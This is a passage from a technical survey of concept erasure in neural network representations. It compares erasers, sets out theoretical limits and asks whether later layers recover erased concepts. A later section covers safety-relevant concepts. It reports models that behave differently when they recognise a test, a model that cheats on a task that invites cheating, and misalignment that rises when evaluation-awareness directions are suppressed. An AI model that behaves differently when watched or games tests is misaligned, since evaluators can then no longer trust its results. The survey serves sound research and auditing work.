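The cap in step 3 applies to each round separately, so over 60 rounds a representation can move about six times the distance to its neighbours. Because u is scaled to length one, MANCE takes a full step even when the tangent space contains almost none of the probe's gradient.

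MANCE follows a manifold that contains all natural representations and has dozens of dimensions. The circle of months is a single curve within it. Staying on the large manifold is meant to protect the other concepts in the text, but it does not keep a representation on the circle. Whether this constraint allows the months to merge depends on each representation's nearest neighbours. If a text about January has neighbours about February, the tangent space includes movement around the circle. But if the months form separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays, the nearest neighbours may all be about January. The tangent space may then include almost no movement towards February, even though erasing parity requires merging the two months.

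Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings: 13 language models with three concepts each, and 40 facial attributes with two sets of control attributes each. For every method, they limited how much accuracy on a control concept, such as profession, could fall, and reported the step within that limit at which the concept probe's accuracy was closest to that of a constant guess. The table gives the average leakage in the 39 language-model settings, in points above a constant guess. "At chance" means within half a point, and the second number in those columns is the number of settings in which the method stayed within the limit.

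| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point budget | At chance | Leakage, 5-point budget | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without tangent constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The difference between MANCE++ and Obliviator was largest for gender. With a five-point budget, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. For photographs with strongly correlated control attributes, MANCE++ stayed within a one-point budget for 19 of 40 attributes, compared with two for Obliviator. Running MANCE after LEACE, INLP or IGBP reduced each method's average leakage to less than two points.

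These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues chose the best step on the test set, where the standard error is about one point, so one of the dozens of steps is likely to land near chance by luck. They measured leakage only with the small MLP that had already missed gender information in Gemma 3 12B. The comparison without the tangent constraint also replaced the individual step sizes with a single global one, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The results for Obliviator are also inconsistent. Another table in the same paper shows it within the one-point budget in only 13 of the 39 settings, with no leakage in any of them.

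MANCE is slower than the linear methods. Erasing gender from one model's vectors took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Each new input also requires a search for its nearest neighbours.

### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep HSIC as the measure of what to remove but reject it as a measure of what to keep. Shrinking a set of vectors towards zero lowers its HSIC with the original representation, although no information is lost. Their eraser is an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns the representation h into a code c of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds h from c and the concept label z. Training minimises

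(average squared reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(c, z).

The decoder receives the label separately, so the code can omit the label without making reconstruction worse. Everything else about h has to pass through the code.

The accompanying theorem assumes that h depends only on the label z and a hidden variable u, that u and z are independent, and that different pairs (u, z) give different representations. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, then the code contains as much information about h as any label-independent function of h can. The proof is short. For a code that is independent of z,

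I(h; c) = H(h | z) − H(h | c, z),

where I is mutual information and H is uncertainty in bits. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, which is as low as it can go.

Protection against nonlinear probes comes entirely from the independence of code and label, which the theorem assumes. Training can only make them approximately independent. Simai and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, which compares the measured HSIC with its values after the labels are randomly shuffled. If code and label were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail the test at the 5% level. With samples of 1,000 tweets, none of 20 failed in either of two datasets. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 failed in one dataset and 10 of 20 in the other. The codes therefore still depended on race, but too weakly for the test to detect with 1,000 tweets.

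On BERT vectors of biographies, the strongest setting left accuracy at 54.7% for gender and 72.3% for profession. A constant guess gets 53.7% for gender. When gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was 74% with the autoencoder, 56% with Obliviator when it had no profession labels, and 61% when it had them. These are the best of five training runs for each method. On vectors from LLaMA 3.2 1B, probes still recovered gender with about 63% accuracy. In one of the tweet datasets, a nearest-neighbour probe recovered race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for an MLP and 50.1% for a constant guess.

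In real data, the concept is rarely independent of other attributes, and in these biographies gender is associated with profession. Simai and colleagues simulated such dependence using a hidden variable u with three coordinates and a four-valued concept, and varied how strongly the concept depended on the first coordinate. Probes stayed near the chance level of 25% at every degree of dependence, so breaking the independence assumption did not cause leakage in this simulation. However, some useful information was lost, because the first coordinate became harder to read from the code as its association with the concept grew. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly readable.

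The even and odd months satisfy the assumption exactly if u is the pair a month belongs to and z is its parity. A perfect code would contain only the pair. But an HSIC penalty with a wide kernel would barely penalize parity, and the reconstruction term does not reward removing it. A permutation test with the same kernel would probably fail to detect it too.

The language model also can't continue its computation from the code itself. Instead, one can decode every code with the same label, so that all inputs appear to have the same concept value. Simai and colleagues did this in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B to make toxic text non-toxic. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807 because the decoder's errors ruined the output. A larger code of 2,048 numbers lowered it to 10.9. With the smaller code, new probes trained on the converted vectors could still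 identify toxic prompts with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8%. The prompt's topic alone gives 71.4%, so much of the remaining information may be about the topic.

Obliviator's output can also have a different number of dimensions from its input. Both methods are better suited to vectors that someone wants to share or classify than to vectors inside a running model. LEOPARD and MANCE return vectors of the original size.

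### How much any eraser can keep

An eraser that completely hides a label z can keep at most H(h | z) bits about the representation h, even if it makes random choices. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) analyses such limits and the conditions that the data and the eraser must meet to reach them. A deterministic eraser can reach the H(h | z) limit only if the classes have the same distribution up to a relabelling of their members. Even and odd months meet this condition because each class has six equally common members.

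An eraser that hides whether a day falls on the weekend must produce each output at the same rate for weekend days and working days. With two different outputs, Saturday would have to go to one and Sunday to the other, and each would need exactly half of the five working days. An eraser without randomness must therefore give all seven days the same output and lose all information about the day, even though the limit is 1.94 bits. A random eraser can reach the limit by sending Wednesday to one of two outputs by coin toss and distributing Saturday and Sunday over the outputs in matching proportions. In real activations, differences between texts could supply this randomness.

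A similar calculation gives the minimum error of a gender-independent profession classifier on the biographies. If a classifier's output is independent of gender, it must predict the same mix of professions for men and women, although the true mixes differ. Profession alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so such a classifier must be wrong for at least 8 to 13% of people, depending on how the difference is distributed over the professions. FaRM lost 24 points of profession accuracy and KRaM lost 29, far more than the association between profession and gender explains.

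A good eraser may exist but be impossible to find. *LEACE* conjectures that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general and supports this with an example from cryptography. If a representation contains a securely encrypted copy of the label, no practical algorithm can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 without the key. Probes would perform at chance and an HSIC estimate would be near zero before any erasure, so an eraser trained on the data would have nothing to remove, even though anyone with the key could still read every label.

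## Whether later layers can use what linear erasure leaves

A probe that recovers an erased concept shows that the information is still present. If a firm shares the vectors with others, this means the erasure has failed, because a recipient can train the same probe. Inside a running model, the remaining information matters only if later layers use it. Those layers were trained on unedited activations, so they may ignore information that a newly trained MLP would find.

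### The argument for blocking only linear predictors

*LEACE* suggests in its introduction that erasing a concept from a network may not require nonlinear methods, because interpretability research has found it useful to describe networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. The argument assumes that networks store concepts in linear subspaces and that each layer takes in its input through linear maps. If both assumptions hold, later layers should be unable to use a concept once an eraser has prevented every linear predictor from recovering it.

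The same introduction limits the argument to families of predictors that are expressive enough relative to the model. If no predictor in such a family can beat a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either. Linear predictors may be expressive enough when only a linear classifier follows the eraser, but they are not when several transformer layers follow it.

The first premise is often true, but a concept can occupy a linear subspace and still remain after linear erasure. For example, the weekday circle lies in a flat plane, yet erasing "weekend" removes only one of the plane's two directions.

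The second premise describes only the first half of what a neuron does. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to it. On the heptagon, erasing "weekend" leaves a coordinate y that equals ±0.434 for Saturday and Sunday. Four neurons can recover the label from it: ReLU(y), ReLU(−y), ReLU(y − 0.434) and ReLU(−y − 0.434). If the next layer adds the first two and subtracts three times the others, it obtains the score

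|y| − 3 ReLU(|y| − 0.434),

which peaks at |y| = 0.434.

| Day | y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.434, 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday, Tuesday | −0.782, 0.782 | −0.262 |
| Friday, Monday | −0.975, 0.975 | −0.648 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.434 separates the weekend from the working days, at least without noise.

Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, which make products even easier to compute. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums, passes one through the function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and multiplies the results. Two of these neurons compute a product exactly:

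SiLU(x₁) · x₂ + SiLU(−x₁) · (−x₂) = x₁x₂.

This product is the quantity that gave away the label of the four points (±1, ±1), which LEACE left unchanged.

A trained network has no particular reason to contain these hand-picked weights.

 

However, even an ordinary ReLU neuron partly undoes the erasure. The average of y is zero for both the weekend and the working days, as LEACE guarantees, but the average of ReLU(y) is 0.22 for the weekend and 0.35 for the working days. The class means differ again, so a new linear probe at the next layer could beat a constant guess. It would take an experiment to find out whether the network's existing weights respond to this difference.

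Concept scrubbing would remove the difference, because it fits a new eraser at every layer. But a layer can use the concept before the next eraser acts. Suppose the layer recovers whether the day falls on a weekend, and passes on only whether that answer matches an unrelated, evenly split yes-or-no variable. The result depends on the weekend variable but does not covary with it, so the next eraser does not remove it.

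### Which geometry trained networks use

Small networks do learn to combine points on circles nonlinearly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks trained to add whole numbers modulo 59. These networks usually place the numbers on a circle. Some add by multiplying coordinates, and others use absolute values. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that all such networks approximate the same map, which takes two points, one on each of two circles, to the point whose angle is the sum of their angles. This map requires multiplying coordinates, as does the rotation proposed for GPT-J's number helix.

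A large language model may represent a cyclic concept on a circle but use other components to do arithmetic with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same components it uses for ordinary sums, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It later converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August halfway around a circle of twelve months.

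Probes found the circle of months or weekdays at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, where the model combines its inputs in layer 18, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The researchers then copied part of the layer-18 activation from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. The model never answered with a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

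This result is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by moving the activation around the circle at the day's token. The model could convert the day's position on the circle to a number at that token, before adding. Deleting the circle's plane at the last token in layer 18 would probably do little, but deleting it at the day's token might prevent the conversion.

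The study also counts against the premise that layers read only linearly. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that carry out most of the addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. On the cyclic questions, about 17 of the 28 multiplied two weighted sums, one for the starting month, day or hour and the other for the number to be added. The evidence covers only addition questions in one model, so questions such as "What month is four months before July?" may involve a different mechanism.

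Number comparison fits the defence of linear erasure better. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The number activations were curved, but moving them along a single direction was enough to change the model's answer. An attention head copied the first number to the position of the second, where the two occupied nearly perpendicular directions. In the plane of those two directions, a straight line separated cases where the first number was larger from cases where the second was.

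An eraser that removed these directions might therefore disable the comparison even if the rest of the curve survived. The model used some neurons in layer 14 to compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 to combine these local results into an overall answer, rather than simply drawing the straight line. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparison, and the line-breaking experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show a model using a curve in six dimensions. Which part of a representation a network uses evidently depends on the task.

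### Edits to networks that are not retrained

In an informal experiment with a 48-layer version of GPT-2, deleting the direction found by a gender classifier midway through the network barely changed the model's output, and the model still used gender to choose pronouns. This doesn't show that linear erasure fails, because a new linear classifier could still recognise gender with 90% accuracy, down from 95%. Like a single round of INLP, the deletion had left most of the difference between the class means in place.

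Deleting one direction found with R-LACE instead lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 50%. GPT-2's output then changed much more, sometimes using "she" where "he" would have been more appropriate. A few sample completions are weak evidence, but they suggest that the frozen layers could not fully make up for losing linearly readable gender information. The damage that concept scrubbing did to language models also suggests this, although some of it may have had other causes.

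A concept can also disappear from a model's output while remaining in its representation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct each feature with a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. In 100 of these networks, two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along one axis. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to stop reconstructing B.

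Afterwards, B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it at an AUROC of only 0.505. Training had pushed B's weighted sum below zero, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Restoring only the constant added to this sum raised the AUROC to 0.815. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also made the output larger, but the output then responded more strongly to A than to B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. A larger output therefore does not by itself show that a concept has been recovered.

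With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, training reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.853 to 0.851. A later layer could have used this small output by multiplying it by a large weight.

Suppression was more thorough when the encoder could change too. With equal learning rates for the encoder and decoder, restoring the constant gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the four hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Training only the other outputs could also weaken B, because B interfered with their reconstruction. More flexible predictors still detected some information about B.

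Samanta and colleagues also applied LEACE to 30 networks in which A and B shared an axis. The AUROC of B's output fell from 0.853 to 0.502, so the existing decoder could not use whatever remained. This is expected under the defence when a single weighted sum follows the eraser. Removing the shared axis more than doubled the reconstruction error for A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

### Training with an eraser in place

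If training continues after erasure, the network can adapt to the edit. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Waterbirds, where an image model must tell landbirds from waterbirds. They combined photographs of 2,066 birds with land or water scenes so that every training landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The background therefore predicted the training labels perfectly, so training strongly favored recovering the background information. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds.

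One experiment applied LEACE at block 9 of the image model DINOv2 and left all the model's weights trainable. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the background directly after the eraser.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probes, original and refitted | Above 0.98 |

LEACE had equalised the class means, but the two backgrounds still had differently oriented covariances, which a quadratic probe can detect. The later layers turned this nonlinear code back into a linear one, so both linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

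The eraser's placement mattered. When Fel and colleagues applied erasers at the last layer, nonlinear probes also failed to recover the background. More generally, they found that training against a probe can move a concept to a new direction, encode it nonlinearly or remove it, so one probe's failure does not show which happened.

A two-layer linear model shows why a fixed eraser is easy to get around. An encoder W turns the input into a representation, a fixed projection P removes the unwanted feature u, and a linear output layer with weights w makes the prediction. Let W_u be the column of W that encodes u. Gradient descent changes it at the rate

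−(Pw) E[δu],

where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. Immediately after exact erasure, with squared loss, E[δu] equals −β, where β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to u. If u is useful, β is not zero, and a new encoding of u starts to grow along Pw, a direction that the projection keeps and the output layer already uses. A refitted linear probe can detect this encoding.

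Refitting the eraser during training did not stop a small network from using the unwanted feature. Fel and colleagues tested a network with one ReLU block before the eraser and another after it. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. When they refitted the eraser every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits, and a fresh erasure lowered accuracy to about 0.50. When they refitted it at least every 10 steps, linear probes explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, but accuracy after a fresh erasure stayed at 0.80. An MLP probe explained 99% of the variance, so the network was still using the feature in a form that linear erasure could not remove.

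The ReLU supplies this form. Let a be a useful feature and b the unwanted one. The part of ReLU(a + b) that changes sign with b is

½ [b + ab / max(|a|, |b|)].

Linear erasure removes the first term. The second term has the same sign as ab. If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, it does not covary with b. Immediately after the first erasure, an MLP probe could explain 98% of the unwanted feature's variance. With further training, the encoding grew stronger and the next block learned to use it.

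When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the eraser and left only a linear output layer, accuracy fell to 0.50, even though an MLP probe still explained 93% of the feature's variance. Erasure causes prediction errors that vary with b. The remaining code does not covary with b, so a linear output layer cannot use it to reduce those errors. These small-network results come from a single training run, but they match the theory that the defence of linear erasure holds when everything after the eraser is linear and can fail once a nonlinear layer follows and training continues.

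## What erasure guarantees mean for safety-relevant concepts

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Nobody can check a claim to have erased it from a model unless the person making the claim states how they labelled the concept, which methods of reading the concept the erasure rules out, on what data the result holds, at which layer and token position, and whether anyone will train the model afterwards. AI developers would like to control evaluation awareness, along with deception, sycophancy, harmfulness and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers have suppressed or removed directions for some of these concepts, but they know little about the shapes in which models store them.

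### Stating a claim in full

Labelling is especially difficult for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually contrast benchmark questions with ordinary user prompts, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on this contrast stop working when the same content appears in a different format. An eraser fitted to the same label might therefore remove information about benchmark format but leave the model able to infer from a request's content that someone is testing it.

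LEACE prevents linear predictors scored with a convex loss from recovering the erased concept. Its guarantee does not cover thresholds, MLPs, or predictors that already have related information about the input, such as its topic.

The guarantee is also exact only on the fitting data. In Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates, fitting an eraser on 100,000 prompts would leave enough sampling error for a linear score to reach an AUROC of about 0.66 on new prompts, by He et al.'s estimate. This assumes that the classes are equally common and Gaussian, and the figure does not apply to new prompts of a different kind.

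*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the depth at which probes can read evaluation awareness shifts with model size, so a layer that works for a small model may be the wrong one for a large model. Further training can also restore what an eraser removed, as happened with information about the backgrounds in the Waterbirds photographs.

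With invented figures, an exact version of the claim might read:

> We fitted LEACE to layer-40 activations at the last prompt token, using 100,000 prompts labelled as benchmark questions or user requests, with both kinds in the same formats. After erasure, no linear predictor of the label has a lower convex loss on these prompts than a constant guess. On 10,000 new prompts in other formats, the best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.58 and the best nonlinear probe 0.74. We tested no other layer or position, and the results apply only to the current weights.

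Anyone who reads this version can see that the concept is still there.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models each have a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, with a peak AUROC above 0.7. A second model that graded their outputs found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of them, and its grades barely correlated with the probe's scores. Adding the direction during generation nevertheless raised the grades by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The Olmo 3 base model already separated the two kinds of prompt before any training as an assistant, so the direction may partly reflect the type of text.

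*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that whether such a direction changes behaviour depends on the strength of the intervention. Steering several layers of an eight-billion-parameter model at once affected three tasks, while random directions had no effect. On one of these tasks, the HarmBench set of harmful requests, the model complied more often when steered towards "evaluation" and less often when steered towards "deployment", a shift of 7.5 percentage points.

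Anthropic found an effect in the opposite direction in an experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. The researchers computed three vectors from matched pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that do not, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent's behaviour when watched and when unwatched. They subtracted these vectors at all layers, at about the highest strength that did not make the outputs degenerate.

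The model then less often mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately but stayed below the level of two earlier, unsteered Claude models. Cooperation with misuse rose most, while deception rose slightly and scored no higher than 4 out of 10 in any transcript. Control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had weaker effects or none.

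Suppressing evaluation awareness made Claude more cooperative with misuse and the smaller model less cooperative. The experiments used different models and different prompts to compute the vectors, and the two directions may represent different things.

Subtracting a fixed vector v from every activation at a layer erases no information at that layer. The difference between the class means stays the same, and a linear probe works exactly as well as before once its constant term is adjusted. Anthropic's experiment therefore shows how the model behaves when its activations shift towards "this is not a test", not how it would behave without information about whether it is being tested.

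Suppression had a similar effect on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that Anthropic steered along both features from a sparse autoencoder and vectors from contrasting prompts. Stated awareness fell, and misaligned responses sometimes became more common.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes reading the model's activations, without steering them, by using a network that translates an activation into a sentence. In one test, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. The network's sentences described the conversation as an exercise that someone would grade, although neither the prompt nor the model's outputs had mentioned grading. This method doesn't need a labelled direction, but it doesn't measure how much the concept affects behaviour.

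The main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is that this effect has not been measured. Anthropic's investigators linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave almost no estimate of how it changed those choices. Changing the prompt can provide an estimate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

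These experiments show that a single direction can influence behaviour related to evaluation awareness. They do not show how many other directions carry the same information, or whether a model represents its degree of suspicion along a line or a curve.

### Deception, sycophancy and harmfulness

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) ranks deception, hallucination and power-seeking among the behaviours that steering vectors amplify most easily. Models may therefore have a coherent direction for deception. But amplification shows only that adding the vector is enough to produce the behaviour, which might continue after that direction is erased. The number of dimensions deception occupies is unknown. Deception is also hard to label, because a model can write a lying character without deceiving anyone. Anthropic found that internal representations in Claude Opus 4.5 conflated role-play with deception.

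The best evidence on the geometry of sycophancy comes from the probes of Avitan and colleagues. The probes could still predict the sycophancy label after LEACE, so removing one direction was not enough. They could hardly predict it once two directions along which the classes differed in covariance were also removed. Such a difference can come from a curve, from several separate directions or from unequal scatter, and the probe results do not distinguish between these causes. They also do not show whether the models would flatter users less after erasure.

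Sycophancy overlaps with harmfulness. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering models towards sycophancy made them comply with more harmful requests, and steering them away from it had roughly the opposite effect. Erasing either concept could therefore change behaviour related to the other.

Harmfulness probably takes up several dimensions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took vectors that make Qwen3.5-27B misbehave and kept only the part of each vector that lay in a k-dimensional subspace. Misbehaviour increased with k, although a low-dimensional subspace accounted for most of the effect. This fits the leakage that Avitan and colleagues found for their safety label after LEACE removed one direction.

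Researchers know more about refusal, the behaviour that harmful requests are meant to trigger. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reviews the research. One group found that removing a single direction stops chat models from refusing. Later researchers found multi-dimensional cones of such directions. Others argue that refusal is affine, meaning the neutral point along the direction is not zero. They therefore move activations to the average for harmless requests, and report that this keeps the model's output from collapsing.

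Adding the same constant to every edited activation does not affect linear guardedness, because it leaves their cross-covariance with the concept unchanged. But it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. LEACE preserves the mean activation, whereas projecting a direction to zero usually shifts it.

### Hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge consists of many facts, so it is the least likely of these concepts to fit on one direction. Given a binary label for whether a text is about pathogens, LEACE would remove one direction, but the differences between pathogens, or between a procedure that works and one that fails, would mostly remain. Nobody knows how models arrange such facts, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that there is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning in general.

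At least one developer restricts access to this knowledge without erasing it from the network. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Lowering a model's reliance on a concept

An eraser can make a model rely less on a concept even if probes can still detect it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a hundred requests that conflicted mildly with the values it learned in training, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. In 42 cases, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering.

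Jalal-Kamali took half the requests and computed the difference between the average layer-40 activations for derailed answers and for other answers. Jalal-Kamali then projected this direction out at all 80 layers, ran the model on the other half of the requests, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. The table shows how many of the 50 test answers derailed.

| Direction removed | First run | Second run |
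|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Random | 19 | 23 |
| Fitted | 9 | 5 |

The fitted direction clearly affects whether answers derail, but 43% of the derailed answers remained in the first run and 22% in the second. Steering along the direction could also move the share of derailed answers anywhere from 0 to 86%.

This edit guarantees almost nothing about probes. The direction is the difference between class means in the unedited model. Edits at earlier layers change the activations that reach layer 40, so the class means there may no longer be equal, and at other layers they probably differ in other directions. This is a minor concern for someone who wants fewer derailed answers, because they can count the answers.

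The case for linear erasure in this role is that it takes little compute, is easy to undo, and lets developers measure its success directly. Developers also have to check for side effects, since removing the fitted direction changed the wording of every answer in Jalal-Kamali's experiment.

Success will also vary between concepts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation for the behaviours that were steered less reliably. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no relation between class separation and success, but it measured separation as the distance between classes, without accounting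 for the spread within each class.

### Measuring whether a concept matters

LEACE is well suited to measuring whether a model relies on a concept because it changes little besides that concept. If erasing the concept changes the model's behaviour much more than removing random directions does, the model probably relied on the concept.

Erasure must remove the right direction, though. In *Centered Ablation*, removing the direction that best discriminated between the classes was the least effective choice. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains how this can happen. It proves that a network can store a feature in a direction almost perpendicular to the one a probe uses to read it, unless the lengths of both vectors are restricted. Deleting the probe's direction would then leave the stored feature almost intact. For binary labels, LEACE avoids this mistake by subtracting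 along the difference between the class means.

If erasing a concept does not change behaviour, a researcher can conclude much less than if it does, because later layers may use a nonlinear remainder of the concept or the fitted direction may be inaccurate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) illustrates the risk with a model that outputs a marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors had a smaller effect, so a researcher who used only vectors would have underestimated how much the marker depended on evaluation awareness.

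The model might also detect the intervention, which would complicate measuring evaluation awareness. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when a vector had been added to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the additions, with no false alarms. These models were trained for the task, and the study added vectors rather than erasing concepts, so it is uncertain whether ordinary models would notice erasure.

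### Promising that nobody can recover a concept

Linear erasure cannot guarantee that a concept is unrecoverable. Such a guarantee must hold for every possible predictor, so it requires the representation to be statistically independent of the concept, which equal class means do not ensure. Nonlinear erasers come closer to independence, but no finite set of probes can prove it, and nonlinear erasure may be intractable in general, as *LEACE* conjectures.

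Erasure guarantees are further limited for hazardous knowledge, because an eraser edits activations but leaves the facts stored in the weights that produce them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the eraser or train it again.

A developer could still make a narrower promise that covers only a specified kind of attacker. For example, they could promise that someone who sees only the edited vectors, has 10,000 labelled examples and uses a specified set of probes will reach an AUROC of at most 0.6. Others can test that promise, and it would be useful to a firm that shares vectors with a known partner.

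### An audit

A developer could check a claim of erasure as follows.

1. Write down the five details and the amount of leakage that would count as failure before fitting the eraser. Set aside enough test data to detect that amount. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is half a percentage point.

2. Train new probes on the edited activations, including linear, quadratic and kernel probes and several MLPs. Choose the best on validation data and report its AUROC and balanced accuracy on the test set. To find out what the probes could miss, take a copy of the edited activations and stretch one coordinate slightly in one class only. The smallest stretch that the probes detect indicates their sensitivity to this kind of leak.

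3. Run the controls that *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) uses: shuffled labels, a network with random weights, and a predictor that sees only the input. Jalal-Kamali added a useful variant. A probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the answers, predicted derailment with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, against 0.87 for the large model. Much of the signal therefore came from the prompts.

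4. Repeat the probes with other codings of the concept. For evaluation awareness, these could be four categories (benchmark, adversarial test, simulated workplace and real use) and a graded estimate of how much a prompt resembles a test. Averaging the activations at each grade and applying principal component analysis would also give the first evidence on geometry. If one component captures nearly all the variance, the averages lie close to a line, and if it takes several, they probably follow a curve. Probes should also run separately within each topic and format, where a concept can be readable even if it is hidden overall.

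5. Test on shifted data. Put benchmark questions into chat format and user requests into benchmark format. Include a dataset that played no part in fitting, as researchers did in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026). Some of the questions should be newer than the model's training data, because a probe may otherwise respond to benchmarks that the model has memorised.

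6. Probe every later layer and other token positions. If a linear probe fails right after the eraser and succeeds three layers later, the network has turned a nonlinear remainder back into a linear signal.

7. Measure behaviour with the eraser on and off, and compare the change with the effects of random directions and of prompts that state or deny the concept. Include unrelated tasks to find side effects.

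8. Repeat the audit after any further training, first with the old eraser and then with a refitted one. If probes can read the concept through the old eraser but not the new one, training has moved it to a different direction. If nonlinear probes succeed even after refitting, the model still encodes the concept in a form that linear erasure cannot remove.
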